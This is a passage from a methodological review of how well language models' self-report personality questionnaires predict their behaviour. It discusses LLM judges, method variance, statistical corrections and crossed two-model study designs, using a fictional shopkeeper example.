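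Length and formatting do not seem to be the explanation. After Contreras controlled for length, formatting and exclamation marks, the correlation between self-reports and judges rose to .67. But the correlation between self-reports and people's ratings also rose, to .30, and the correlation between people and judges was .58. The product of .67 and .58 is .39, so the shortfall shrinks from .14 to .09.

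The second component could also come from the choice of requests. People and judges read replies to the same 20 requests, while the models' self-reports were about their behavior in general. If those requests made some models look unusually responsive, people and judges would agree more for that reason alone, and the inequality could fail even if there were no standard that only models share. In that case, the judges would just be better than people at detecting whatever the self-reports measure.

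The statistical evidence is also thin. With only 25 models, the 95% confidence interval for the gap between .18 and .32 runs from −.36 to +.07, so a single common factor remains possible. A direct comparison of .53 with .18 gives p = .04, but such a difference could have appeared on any of five scales, and a standard correction for five tests would require a p below .01. The other scales don't show a consistent pattern. On verbosity, the self-reports were closer to people's ratings than to the judges'.

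An earlier version of the paper formally rejected a single factor, but it had failed to reverse-score some items. With those items reversed, Contreras describes the pattern as suggestive. The pattern is still a reason for caution, because a researcher who used only LLM judges would have reported a respectable correlation of .53 for responsiveness, with no way of knowing that people's ratings gave .18.

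### Close agreement on steered personalities

In other studies, LLM judges match human ratings far better. In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) changed a model's personality by steering, which means adding a fixed pattern of numbers to the model's internal activity while it writes. For each of ten traits, such as outgoing, careless or calm, they collected replies to five questions at four strengths, from suppressing the trait to strongly amplifying it. Three human experts and two LLM judges, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated the 200 replies without knowing the steering strength.

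Both judges' ratings correlated with the experts' average at .87 or higher for every trait, and at .91 on average. In Contreras's study, judges' and people's ratings of individual replies correlated at .14 for deference, the lowest, to .60 for guardedness, the highest, even though Contreras chose the 300 replies to cover a wide range of judges' scores.

The steering produced very large differences. On a scale from 0 to 100, GPT-4.1 mini's average score for outgoing replies ran from 23 to 98 depending on the strength, and its score for careless ones from 1 to 96. Almost any rater could put such replies in order. If judges and people make equal and independent errors, their correlation is

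r = V / (V + E)

where V is the variance of the real differences between replies and E is the variance of each rater's errors. At r = .91, V is about ten times E. If the replies had differed only a third as much, V would be a ninth as large, and equally accurate raters would correlate at about .53. That is close to the average of .51 in Contreras's study, although the two figures are not strictly comparable, because Contreras's average compares models and not individual replies.

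However, the size of the differences does not seem to explain everything. The model resisted some kinds of steering, and its average score for self-interest only moved from 5 to 21. Based on the agreement of .94 for outgoing replies, the same formula predicts about .42 for self-interest. The actual agreement was .89 for GPT-4.1 mini and .90 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. With 20 replies per trait, the confidence interval around .89 is wide, from about .74 to .96, but all of it is well above .42.

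The calculation is rough, since the steering ranges come from different questions, and the five questions for each trait may have produced varied replies regardless of steering strength. Still, the judges apparently did more than distinguish the extremes. Feng and colleagues probably also had better human ratings, because they averaged ratings from three experts in personality psychology, whereas Contreras relied on recruits from a survey website, who often disagreed about abstract qualities like responsiveness.

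Several human checks of LLM judges mostly test pairs of texts with very different scores. For *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), people compared pairs in which the judge had scored one text below 20 and the other above 70. For *Steering at the Source* (2026), one text had scored above 80 and the other between 10 and 30. High agreement on such pairs shows that the judge can detect obvious differences, but it is little evidence that the judge can rank 30 shopkeepers who are all fairly pleasant.

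Checks that include less obvious cases give more moderate results. In *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026), four annotators who didn't know which trait the prompt had called for saw a clear trait in 79% of 100 replies. The LLM judge detected the intended trait in 82% of the replies where the annotators had recognized it. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), one of the researchers rated Big Five traits in persona dialogues, matching the judge exactly 62% of the time and coming within a point 88% of the time. The 88% is less impressive than it sounds, because two people choosing at random on a five-point scale would be within a point of each other 52% of the time.

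A judge that is good enough for measuring how strongly a model plays a trait may still be a poor choice for validating a questionnaire. Without assuming a single common factor, three correlations are possible together only if

r(self, people) = p · q ± at most √[(1 − p²)(1 − q²)]

where p is the correlation between self-report and judges and q is the correlation between judges and people. If p is .53, as for responsiveness, and q is .91, as in the steering study, the self-report could correlate with people's ratings at anything from .13 to .83. If q is .59, the figure Contreras found, the range runs from −.37 to almost 1.

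## How far self-reports predict behavior

Some behavior can be measured without a rater, for example by counting the cards a model turns over or comparing the probabilities it assigns to different replies. The same model may still produce both the self-report and the behavior, but a judge's opinion can't create a correlation between them. In several studies that measured behavior this way, self-reports and behavior were almost unrelated. That seems hard to reconcile with the correlations of up to .92 that Zhang and colleagues found between personas' self-reports and their behavior.

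### Twelve models and five behavior scores

Han and colleagues tested 12 instruction-tuned models, from a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and LLaMA 3.1 405B. Each model answered a Big Five questionnaire and another about self-regulation, the ability to control impulses and pursue goals. In separate conversations, it played the card game, took the conformity test, sorted words in the implicit bias test, and answered factual questions while rating its confidence. The factual questions gave two honesty scores, one for how far the model's confidence exceeded its accuracy and one for how much its confidence changed when it saw its answer again.

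For most pairs of trait and behavior, the researchers took the expected direction of the association from studies of people. Extraverted people tend to take more risks, for example, and conscientious people fewer. For each model, the researchers estimated whether runs with a higher trait score also showed more of the behavior. About 24% of these associations were statistically significant. Of those, 52% had the expected direction, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

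The published percentages imply roughly 84 significant associations, about 44 of them (52%) in the human direction. Even if all 84 were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from 42% to 63%, so the result is consistent with a weak tendency in the human direction but not a strong one.

The 24% is also puzzling, because chance alone should produce only about 5% at a 5% significance threshold. Perhaps some settings shift a model's self-reports and behavior together, in ways unrelated to human personality. Or the analysis may have treated nearly identical runs as more independent than they were. Kocielnik and colleagues provide some support for the second explanation. They correlated Big Five scores with similar tasks in 11 models, and only 3 of 88 correlations were significant.

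Larger models did somewhat better. The share of all associations, significant or not, that were in the human direction was 43% to 50% for the smaller LLaMA and Qwen models, 64% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3 235B. Only Qwen3 235B was clearly above chance. Size cannot be the whole explanation, since LLaMA 3.1 405B is larger and was not clearly above chance. Qwen 235B was also the model whose stated intentions stopped predicting its behavior when Kocielnik and colleagues moved the questionnaire to another conversation. Its 82% may be a real exception, but nobody has shown that it holds on other tests.

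### What an agreeable persona changed

Han and colleagues then gave the models personas built from trait words, one agreeable and one self-regulated, and compared them with the models' default behavior. The agreeable persona was easy to detect from self-reported agreeableness (β = 3.95) but not from sycophancy (β = 0.03, p = .67).

These coefficients come from logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome, here whether a run used the persona. A one-standard-deviation rise in a score multiplies the odds that the run used the persona by e^β. This factor is about 52 for self-reported agreeableness, with the other trait scores held constant, and 1.03 for sycophancy.

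Converting the coefficients to correlations allows a rough comparison with other studies. If half of the runs used the persona and the scores were normally distributed in each half, a β of 3.95 would correspond to a correlation of about .78 between persona and self-report, and a β of 0.03 to a correlation below .02.

The sycophancy result depended somewhat on how the prompt introduced the persona, with β ranging from −0.05 to 0.32 across three versions. At least one of these results was significant. By the same conversion, 0.32 is a correlation of about .16. Even with that highest value, the formula for a common cause gives an expected correlation between self-reported agreeableness and sycophancy of .78 × .16, or about .12, so the two scores would be almost unrelated even though one model produced both after reading the same prompt.

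The self-regulated persona also raised self-reported self-regulation (β between 2.2 and 2.9) but had no significant effect on the card game (β between −0.14 and 0.20).

The design made large behavioral effects less likely because it compared an agreeable persona with a default assistant, and instruction tuning had already made the models describe themselves as more agreeable. If their default behavior was also agreeable, the persona could change it only a little. Comparing extremely agreeable and extremely disagreeable characters, like those in Marta's shop, would have been a stronger test.

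### A fair human standard

Broad traits only weakly predict single acts in people, so it would be unfair to expect a strong correlation from a model. But Han and colleagues used a lenient standard, mostly checking whether the relationship was in the expected direction.

Suppose a psychologist tests 27 people, the number of runs per model, on a trait and a behavior whose true correlation is .20. The observed correlation will have the right sign about 84% of the time. It will be significant only about 17% of the time, but nearly all of those results will have the right sign. If the true correlation were .08, as it is between agreeableness and offers in the Ultimatum Game, about 86% of significant results would have the right sign. For the models, that share was 52%, so the weakness of human traits as predictors does not explain the result.

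A better explanation is that runs of one model, unlike people, hardly differ from one another in lasting ways, as Kocielnik and colleagues' repeated Big Five scores showed. Han and colleagues' main result is good evidence that small fluctuations in a model's self-report do not predict its behavior, but weak evidence about whether lasting differences between models or personas would.

The human standard should be higher when the behavior score combines many acts. The psychologist Seymour Epstein argued in 1979 that single acts are as unreliable as single questionnaire items, and that researchers should average behavior over many occasions. If a trait correlates at r₁ with one act, and the acts correlate with one another at s on average, its correlation with the average of k acts is

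r(k) = r₁ · √k / √[1 + (k − 1) · s]

If a self-report correlates at .20 with a single act (r₁) and the acts correlate at .20 with each other (s), averaging ten acts raises the self-report's correlation with behavior to .38, and no number of acts can raise it above .45. If the acts correlate at .40, as people's behavior in different economic games does, averaging ten acts raises it to .29, and the ceiling is .32. Aggregation helps most when the acts are varied. Repeating one nearly identical act helps very little, because at s = .90 the ceiling is .21.

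Many persona studies already average over dozens or hundreds of responses. For those studies, a benchmark of .20 is too low, and one between .30 and .45 may be fairer. *Your LLM, Your Style* similarly describes behavioral data as a record of what someone does across a range of structured situations.

Laboratory tasks are a partial exception because researchers design many of them to produce the same effect in almost everyone, which leaves few differences between people for a questionnaire to predict. That may be why agreeableness only weakly predicts how people play economic games, and why people's explicit and implicit bias scores barely correlate. A model whose questionnaire answers barely predict its behavior on such a task may be no less consistent than a person.

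### Are the tasks good tests of the traits?

In the card game, the prompt gives the number of good and bad cards and the points for each, and tells the model to maximize its points. Suppose one of the 32 cards is bad, good cards earn 10 points each, and the bad card costs 100 and ends the game. With m cards left, turning another one is worth it on average if

10 · (m − 1) > 100

which is true while more than 11 cards remain. The best answer is therefore 21 (22 is equally good), however bold or timid the player is. A model that does the arithmetic will give that answer with or without a persona, and one that gets it wrong will look cautious or reckless. The task also suits self-regulation badly, because the model commits to a number at the start and never faces the temptation to turn just one more card.

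The honesty scores have a similar problem. A model's overconfidence depends on its knowledge, how its developer trained it to express confidence, and whether it detects the invented names in some of the questions. A conscientious persona might admit ignorance more readily, but it can't add to the model's knowledge.

Sycophancy is a more natural test of agreeableness, since agreeable people dislike conflict. But the prompt asks the model for "the most ethical decision", and an agreeable character could reasonably care more about the people in the dilemma than about pleasing the user. The score also counts every switch to the user's opinion, so a model that picked "yes" or "no" at random would switch half of the time even if the user had no influence on it.

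Human evidence that agreeableness predicts sycophancy is also limited. To support this expectation, Han and colleagues cite a 2008 study whose title is about theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think or feel. If the direction of the relationship is uncertain even in people, a model that does not show the expected direction has not clearly failed.

These tasks are reasonable tests of whether a model takes risks with cards or gives in to a user. Most of them are poor tests of broad personality traits, and a stronger test would use behavior that more obviously reflects the trait.

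### Questionnaires compared with the probability of a reply

Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) used behavior closer to ordinary conversation in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Psychology*, another version of their paper on obvious item wording. They took 104 real messages, such as requests to chatbots and letters to an advice column, each with five prepared replies. In earlier research, 681 people had rated how well these replies matched their own thinking and filled in short questionnaires. A reply counted as relevant to a trait or value if its ratings correlated with people's scores on it above .30 or below -.30.

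For eight open-weight models, the researchers calculated the probability of each reply and averaged the log probabilities for each trait and value. They used these averages to rank five traits and ten values for each model, then compared the rankings with those from questionnaires. The table shows the average rank correlation across the models.

| Comparison | Ten values | Five traits |
|---|---|---|
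| Long questionnaire and short questionnaire | .74 | .77 |
| Reply probabilities and long questionnaire | .31 | .26 |
| Reply probabilities and short questionnaire | .28 | .11 |

Two questionnaires correlated at about .75, but a questionnaire and the reply probabilities correlated at .31 or less. The .75 is inflated as a benchmark because the 10-item Big Five questionnaire is a short version of the 44-item one. The low correlations for traits are also very uncertain. With only five traits to rank, random rankings would often correlate at .50 or −.50, and results for individual models ranged from −.80 to .90. If the eight models were independent, the average of .26 for traits would be compatible with no relationship. The average of .31 for values is less likely to be chance.

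Results from different questionnaires may agree partly because the wording makes it obvious what each item measures. When asked whether an item measured a particular trait or value, the models averaged F1 scores of .68 to .84, depending on the questionnaire. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls with missed items and false alarms.) For the prepared replies, the average was .10. For example, one reply that counted as relevant to agreeableness is about whether to invite a girlfriend to a weekly cinema trip with a friend.

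Song and colleagues also found that a reply's trait explained only about 2% of the variance in reply probabilities, no more than random grouping would, and concluded that the models may have no stable dispositions. The measure may be too noisy to support that conclusion. The published formula uses the probability of the whole reply, which falls with every added word. If each word has a probability of .20, the natural logarithm of the reply's probability is about −16 for 10 words and −97 for 60. Differences in length could easily hide any preference for agreeable replies. As written, the formula also averages replies that agreeable people liked with replies that they disliked, since both passed the .30 threshold.

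A fairer test would compare the five replies to the same message and adjust for length. Still, very little agreement remained without a persona prompt, a shared rating scale or a visible questionnaire, which shows that using the same model for both measurements does not by itself create strong agreement.

### One persona in surveys, essays and chat

Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025), in *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, compared the same personas across five kinds of task. The personas were happy or sad, had one of six occupations, held one of four political positions, or combined high and low levels of the Big Five traits. Five models with 3 to 70 billion parameters answered surveys, wrote an 800-word personal story, wrote social media posts, answered single questions such as what music they liked, and answered a follow-up from another model.

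A scoring key turned the survey answers into labels such as "introverted" or "extraverted". GPT-4o, which played none of the personas, labeled everything else. The researchers measured consistency with entropy:

H = −Σ p · log(p) / log(n)

Here n is the number of possible labels and p is the share of responses with each label. Entropy is 0 if every response gets the same label and 1 if the labels are evenly spread. With two labels, an entropy of .25 means about 96% of responses get the same label.

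For personality personas, the average entropy of the personality labels ranged from .25 to .42 across models. Personas were most consistent in surveys, stories and posts, and less consistent when answering questions in a chat. In chat, the traits specified in the prompt were not significantly more consistent than the traits it left out. A developer who checked a persona with a survey would therefore overestimate how reliably it shows in conversation.

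Some of that difference probably comes from the questions. Someone's politics rarely come up when they describe their taste in music, and the researchers counted a response with no clear label as inconsistent. Some may also come from the scoring, because GPT-4o's labels matched the researchers' only moderately well (a kappa of .68, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). But GPT-4o labeled the stories and posts too, and those were consistent, so the scoring is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

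A persona can also have low entropy without being accurate. A model that sounds conscientious whatever the prompt says will have an entropy of 0 even when it is told to play a careless character. The researchers therefore checked which labels appeared, and found that models had trouble sustaining careless and antagonistic characters. Unless the prompt said otherwise, the models tended to sound happy, agreeable and conscientious. This supports the suspicion that the agreeable persona in Han and colleagues' study had little room to change the models' behavior.

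### Later tests with more closely matched questions

*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* removes most of the mismatch between questionnaire and task. The researchers reworded questionnaire statements about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness as statements about giving advice, for example that people who are upset with someone should try to put themselves in that person's shoes. They turned each statement into scenarios with two actions, one that fits the statement and one that contradicts it. After three people checked every scenario, 2,262 scenarios remained.

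In one scenario, a user has five minutes to book a discounted trip to Iceland and has not checked their savings or work schedule. Grok 4 advised booking it, while all ten people who judged the scenario preferred to wait. An LLM judge decided only which of the two actions a model had recommended, and its decisions matched the researchers' in all 100 cases they checked.

For the comparison with self-reports, the researchers used only scenarios on which fewer than 70% of people agreed, so that common sense would not determine the answer. All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, but most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. The models' ranking on the questionnaire also often differed from their ranking in the scenarios.

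The difference in how the two measures rank the models is stronger evidence than the difference in level. The midpoint of a rating scale isn't equivalent to choosing the bolder action in half the scenarios, and a cautious adviser could recommend that action in many dilemmas that divide people. But a questionnaire that measured impulsiveness should at least rank the more impulsive models above the less impulsive ones. The scenarios came from the questionnaire statements and each model's score averaged many scenarios, so the usual explanations for a low correlation, mismatched content and too few observations, don't apply.

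Contreras found a similar result in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. Among the measures that needed no rater, the clearest agreement was a correlation of .35 between self-reported verbosity and how often the models offered further help (95% confidence interval .01 to .64). Both studies included newer models than Han and colleagues used, so the weak relationship is not limited to small or old models.

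### Why some correlations are near .9 and others near zero

The highest figures depend partly on how they were calculated. Zhang and colleagues' .92 comes from correlating the facets within each persona, and their comparable figure across personas is .80, for the scenario choices. The other studies differ in what varies between the cases and in how much the questionnaire and the task overlap.

| Study | What varies | Questionnaire and task | Same conversation? | What scores the behavior | Result |
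|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Personas | Close: the same six facets | Unclear | Preset points | .80 |
| Serapio-García and colleagues | Personas with stated traits | Fairly close: posts that can express the trait | No | Text-analysis tool | .67 |
| Reusens and colleagues | Personas | Depends on the task | No | Key for surveys, LLM judge for the rest | Consistent in surveys and essays, less so in chat |
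| Han and colleagues, with personas | Persona or default | Distant | No | Rule | Large change in self-report, little in behavior |
| Han and colleagues, without personas | Settings of one model | Distant | No | Rule | 52% of significant results in the human direction |
| Kocielnik and colleagues, sycophancy | Settings and the policy in the questionnaire | Very close | Yes | Rule | .47 |
| Kocielnik and colleagues, sycophancy | Settings and the policy in the questionnaire | Very close | No | Rule | −.07 |
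| Song and colleagues | Traits or values within one model | Same concepts, different wording | No | Output probability | .11 to .31 |
| *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* | Models | Very close | No | LLM judge that identifies the chosen action | Poor prediction |
| *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* | Models | Close | No | People | .09 on average |

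In every row, the model that answered the questionnaire also produced the behavior. The results still range from no correlation to .80, so using the same model for both does not guarantee a high correlation.

For personas with stated traits, the formula r = a · b explains most of the range in r, the correlation between questionnaire scores and behavior. The correlation between prompt and questionnaire, a, is almost always strong. In *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026), a study of simulated social networks, the trait levels in the prompts correlated at .94 on average with scores on a 120-item questionnaire. The correlation between prompt and behavior, b, depends on the task. It was about .77 for the social media posts in Serapio-García and colleagues' study and at most about .16 for sycophancy in Han and colleagues'. With a at .94, the formula gives an r of about .72 for the posts and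 at most about .15 for sycophancy.

The link can be strong for one behavior and absent for another in the same study. *Logarithmic Scores, Power-Law Discoveries* (2026) used simulated people with assigned personalities to evaluate AI agents. Agreeableness in the prompt correlated at .75 with how much trust the simulated people gained, and neuroticism correlated at .76 with their peak frustration. Extraversion correlated at only .06 with engagement. According to the researchers, engagement depended on whether the agent was making progress with the task, which left little for personality to influence. The task also mattered in Zou and colleagues' study, where users could see conscientiousness in a travel-planning chatbot but not in a tutoring one.

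A stated trait is therefore not enough for self-reports to predict behavior, since Han and colleagues' personas had one and their sycophancy hardly changed. Closely matched questions are not enough either, as the two comparisons of 25 models show. The highest correlations come from studies with both a prompt that conveys the trait and a task in which it can easily show. In Kocielnik and colleagues' study, the questionnaire partly served as such a prompt because it was in the conversation. Apart from the comparison of shared and separate conversations, no study in the table changes one of these features while holding the others constant, so their relative importance is uncertain.

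When a study compares different models rather than personas played by one model, no prompt tells one model to be more impulsive than another. Any agreement between the models' self-reports and their behavior has to come from training, which may affect what a model says about itself without affecting what it does. A developer can expect a questionnaire to show whether a model has understood a persona prompt, but has much less reason to expect it to show which of two models will give more reckless advice.

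### Low correlations and method variance

Method variance can be a problem even when self-reports and behavior are uncorrelated, because the two measures don't always share it. A questionnaire score may depend mostly on a model's tendency to pick high numbers, and a behavior score mostly on its tendency to pick option B. If those two tendencies are unrelated, they make both scores less accurate and push the correlation toward zero.

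Suppose 20% of the variance in each score comes from the trait, 60% from response habits and 20% from random error, and the true correlation between the traits is .50. If the habits behind the two scores are unrelated, the observed correlation is .20 × .50, or .10. Most of the variance in both scores comes from the method, but the only visible sign of this is the weak correlation.

Habits that push the two scores in opposite directions can cancel even that. If the habits in this example correlate at −.17, they contribute .60 × −.17, or about −.10, and the observed correlation is zero.

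If response bias differs between models as much as Meyer and colleagues found, it could hide a moderate relationship in any comparison of models that does not control for it. About half of Contreras's items were reverse-keyed before the final selection, which should have reduced the problem in that study. Han and colleagues compared runs of the same model, so only a bias that changes with the temperature or the system prompt could affect their analysis.

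## Study designs that separate the sources

Method variance can account for most of a correlation of .60, and it can be substantial even when the correlation is near zero. Researchers can try to correct for it statistically afterwards or collect the data differently. The statistical corrections are weak, but they take almost no effort, which is probably why they are so popular.

### Statistical repairs

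A biased study can easily pass Harman's single-factor test, which detects bias only if one factor explains more than half of the variance. In an invented example, two questionnaires have 12 items each and measure unrelated traits. Each item's variance is 40% trait, 25% shared method and 35% random error, so items correlate at .65 within a questionnaire and at .25 between questionnaires. The first factor explains 46% of the variance, so the study passes. Yet the two questionnaire scores correlate at .37, entirely because of the shared method.

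The test can also indicate method bias where there is none. If the trait accounted for 65% of each item's variance, with no method variance, and the two traits really correlated at .80, the first factor would explain 60% of the total variance. Podsakoff and colleagues advise against using the test in any situation. The test also does not remove any bias it detects.

A marker variable is a measure that resembles the others in format but should be unrelated to them in content. For Marta, it could be a rating from 1 to 5 of how much she enjoys train journeys. The researcher assumes that any correlation with the marker comes from the method, and removes it:

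adjusted r = (r − r_M) / (1 − r_M)

Here r_M is the marker's correlation with the other measures, usually the smallest one. If r is .60 and r_M is .20, the adjusted correlation is .50.

A marker can detect a tendency toward high numbers, but not an assumption that agreeable people give discounts, because that assumption has nothing to do with trains. This version of the method also assumes that the bias affects every measure equally, which is implausible when one measure is a rating and the other is a number of dollars. It is also hard to find a topic unrelated to a persona's character, since a model playing a very agreeable shopkeeper might well have her say that she loves trains.

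The third repair adds a latent method factor, an unmeasured influence on every item, to the statistical model. The data may not contain enough information to estimate it. The 24 items above fit a model with unrelated traits and 25% method variance, but they fit equally well with no method variance and a true correlation of .38 between the traits. Both versions produce correlations of .65 within questionnaires and .25 between questionnaires, so no analysis of those items can distinguish the two. Statisticians call such a model unidentified, and Podsakoff and colleagues warn that this problem is likely when the method affects all items about equally or when there are few items per trait.

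A more promising approach is to measure the suspected habit and control for it. Podsakoff and colleagues consider this valuable when researchers can identify the source of the bias and measure it well. That is fairly easy with personas. A balanced questionnaire shows how far each persona leans toward high numbers, and a partial correlation can hold that lean constant. But this approach controls only for the habits the researcher thought to measure.

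### Changing how the data are collected

Procedural steps keep the shared influence out of the data in the first place. The table runs roughly from weaker to stronger.

| Step | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| A new conversation for the task | The effect of visible questionnaire answers | The same model, persona prompt and settings |
| Balanced item keying and shuffled option labels | A general lean toward high numbers or one letter | Flattering answers |
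| Behavior scored by a rule | A judge's standards and errors | The enactor's habits, and any flaws in the task |
| Several human raters who cannot see the prompt | Standards that only models share | Halo, and stereotypes that people and models share |
| A self-report from a different model | Habits and interpretations peculiar to the enactor | The persona prompt, and similarities in training |
| A self-report from the person simulated | Any model's influence on the self-report | The person's own errors |

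Starting a new conversation separates two measurements of a language model more completely than a delay separates two measurements of a person. Podsakoff and colleagues report that an hour's delay hardly changes people's correlations, whereas three weeks to a month lowers them appreciably. In a new conversation, a model immediately loses access to the earlier text, unless the product carries memories between chats, and waiting another month adds nothing. Every persona study should start a new conversation between measurements because doing so can make a correlation vanish, as the sycophancy results showed.

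In people, the reverse-keyed items used to balance a questionnaire can lower its reliability and create factors that reflect only the wording. For a model, a drop in Cronbach's alpha after balancing may be a good sign, because yes-saying may have been what made the items agree. Varying the response scale also helps. In one analysis that Podsakoff and colleagues cite, the correlation between employees' helpfulness and their performance ratings was 39% larger when both scales had the same number of points. It is therefore slightly better for a judge to rate Marta's kindness from 0 to 100 than to use the questionnaire's 1-to-5 scale.

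Organizational researchers sometimes split a team at random and have half the members rate the boss and the other half rate the results. Persona researchers could do the same with human users. If some users had rated the travel-planning chatbot's personality and others had rated the experience of using it, one person's delight with an itinerary could not have raised both scores. Dividing the ratings between copies of a single model does not help, because the copies are all the same source.

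Taking the self-report from a different model requires modest extra computation. In Zhang and colleagues' study, evaluating one persona took 192 model calls, 90 of them for the questionnaire, so having a second model answer it would increase the total by a little under half. They could even use their existing data. Their four models answered the questionnaire and acted as the same 75 well-known personas, from identical descriptions, so they could correlate one model's self-reports with another's behavior and see how far the correlation falls from .80.

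Asking the person whom the persona imitates separates the sources most thoroughly, but the correlation then measures whether the persona acts as the person describes themselves, not whether it predicts its own behavior. A persona could predict its own behavior perfectly and still be a poor copy of the person.

### The shuffled-persona check

Some of the agreement between a persona's self-report and its behavior may come from traits that the model gives to every character. To find out how much is specific to the persona, the researcher compares its behavior with its own self-report and with the self-reports of the other personas. If Marta's behavior profile correlates at .80 with her own self-report and at .65, on average, with those of the other shopkeepers, only the difference of .15 is specific to her.

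This matters most for correlations across several traits within one persona. When the correlation is across personas, as with agreeableness and discounts, random shuffling reduces it to about zero whatever the model's habits are, so the check becomes an ordinary significance test.

Zhang and colleagues ranked all 75 self-reports by how well they fitted each persona's behavior. On average, a persona's own self-report ranked about 11th for the scenario choices and 15th for the open answers, compared with about 38th by chance. When they shuffled the persona labels 10,000 times within each combination of model and prompt type, the shuffled labels almost never produced ranks this good. The result held for personas built from ordinary chats, although the scenario choices picked out the right self-report only 8% to 9% of the time, compared with 1% by chance.

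Different trait words in the prompts are enough to pass this check, so a stricter version shuffles only among personas whose prompts state the same traits.

### Personas with the same trait wording

A researcher could hold the prompt's trait level constant by writing 20 life stories and combining each with five levels of agreeableness, which makes 100 shopkeepers. The researcher then subtracts the average for each trait level from both scores and correlates the remainders to test whether the answers provide any information beyond the adjective in the prompt.

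This subtraction leaves little variation, so random error matters more. If the remaining differences have a reliability of .30 in the self-reports and .50 in the discounts, their correlation cannot exceed √(.30 × .50), or about .39. Researchers therefore need to repeat both measurements in new conversations and estimate these reliabilities before they can interpret a low correlation.

Existing data might be enough for a first attempt. Serapio-García and colleagues combined 50 biographies with 45 trait settings to produce their social media posts, so someone could run this check without generating any new text. (Biographies about mushroom ravioli may not leave much to find.)

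### A crossed design with two models

The most informative design has several models take each role. In this invented study, models A and B each play the same 100 shopkeepers. As each shopkeeper, the model answers an agreeableness questionnaire and haggles in a separate conversation. Model A, model B and a panel of people then rate the shopkeeper's kindness in all 200 haggling conversations, without seeing the persona prompts. The table shows the correlations between self-reported agreeableness and rated kindness.

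| Who answers | Who acts | People rate | A rates | B rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | .50 | .61 | .55 |
| A | B | .36 | .47 | .41 |
| B | A | .34 | .39 | .45 |
| B | B | .46 | .51 | .57 |

With people as the raters, the same-model correlations average .48 and the cross-model correlations .35. The difference is the same-source excess:

excess = (r_AA + r_BB) / 2 − (r_AB + r_BA) / 2 = .48 − .35 = .13

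The first letter is the respondent and the second is the enactor. Each model appears once in each role on both sides of the subtraction, so if A gives more reliable questionnaire answers than B, or if B's behavior is easier to predict, that advantage roughly cancels out.

A researcher who used one model for everything would have found .61 with A or .57 with B, an average of .59. That is .24 above the cross-model correlation with human raters, and the table shows where the .24 comes from:

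- .13 comes from having one model answer and act.
- .06 comes from having one model answer and rate. A's self-reports correlate at .61 with A's ratings of its own haggling, for example, but at .55 with B's ratings of the same conversations.
- .05 comes from using any model as the rater instead of people.

The last of these is not necessarily bias, since a model may rate more consistently than a small panel. If the people's ratings had a reliability of .70 and the models' ratings .85, that difference alone would account for about .04 of the .05.

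To estimate the uncertainty, the researcher draws 100 personas at random from the original 100 several thousand times, allowing repeats and keeping each persona's scores together, and recalculates the excess each time. If the two models' self-reports correlate at .70 and people's ratings of the two models' behavior correlate at .50, the 95% confidence interval for the excess is about .05 to .21. With a separate set of 100 personas for each of the four correlations, it would be about −.03 to .29, so using the same personas throughout makes the estimate much more precise. For the .06, the interval is about .01 to .11 for either enactor alone, if the two models' ratings correlate at .80.

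These intervals cover only the choice of personas. With two models, the study cannot show what would happen with a third.

If all scores are standardized, the excess equals half the covariance between two differences: how much more agreeable A rates a shopkeeper than B does, and how much kinder A is than B when playing that shopkeeper. In this example, the two differences correlate at .34. Because both models received the same prompt, anything they understood in the same way cancels out of these differences. The excess therefore cannot come from both models reading "very agreeable" alike, but the remaining .35 may come entirely from that shared reading.

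### Why the excess is a lower bound

Models A and B probably learned from much of the same text, so B may share some of A's habits and stereotypes. The cross-model correlations will then contain some of the influence that the design is supposed to remove. If using a single model adds m to a correlation, and the two models' influences correlate at q, the cross-model correlations still contain q · m. Therefore

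excess = m · (1 − q), and m = excess / (1 − q)

If A and B had nothing in common, m would be .13. If q were .56, m would be about .30, and only .18 of the .48 would be free of the shared influence. The .56, used again only as an illustration, is the average correlation between the errors of strong judges in Hossain and colleagues' study. An excess near zero is weak evidence that a study is free of method variance, because two very similar models would also produce one.

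However, only part of m is bias. Suppose model A reads a shopkeeper's life story and pictures a stern woman, while model B pictures a shy and generous one. A gives her a low agreeableness score and haggles hard when playing her. A's questionnaire then predicts A's behavior better than B's questionnaire does, because A's score and behavior both follow from how A pictures her. That prediction is useful to someone who plans to use A in a shop.

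A response habit could produce the same excess. If the excess remains with balanced items, shuffled labels and a rule that counts the discounts, a habit is less likely to explain it, and real knowledge of how the model will act is more likely to.

### Do models predict their own behavior better than others do?

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence that a language model can predict its own behavior better than another model can. The researchers trained Llama 70B to predict simple properties of its own answers, such as whether it would reply with an even number, and trained GPT-4o on the same facts about Llama. Llama's predictions were 17 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4o's. But the models needed this training, since without it they did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. They also failed to predict properties of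 longer outputs, such as stories.

A model is also more similar to itself than to any other model, which might be enough to explain such an advantage. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested this with 21 open models, some of which differed only in the random seed used in training. They asked each model which of two sentences was better English, and compared its answers with the probabilities that it and every other model assigned to the sentences. The more alike two models were, the better one's answers matched the other's probabilities. After accounting for similarity, they found that a model had no further advantage in predicting itself.

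*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests an interpretation that fits both results, in which models predict themselves better because they can draw on their own learned concepts, not necessarily because they observe their own processing. A persona study does not have to settle the mechanism, but the similarity result is a reason to add a close relative of model A to the crossed design. If A's self-reports predict the relative's behavior as well as they predict A's own, the excess reflects what the two models have in common rather than information specific to A.

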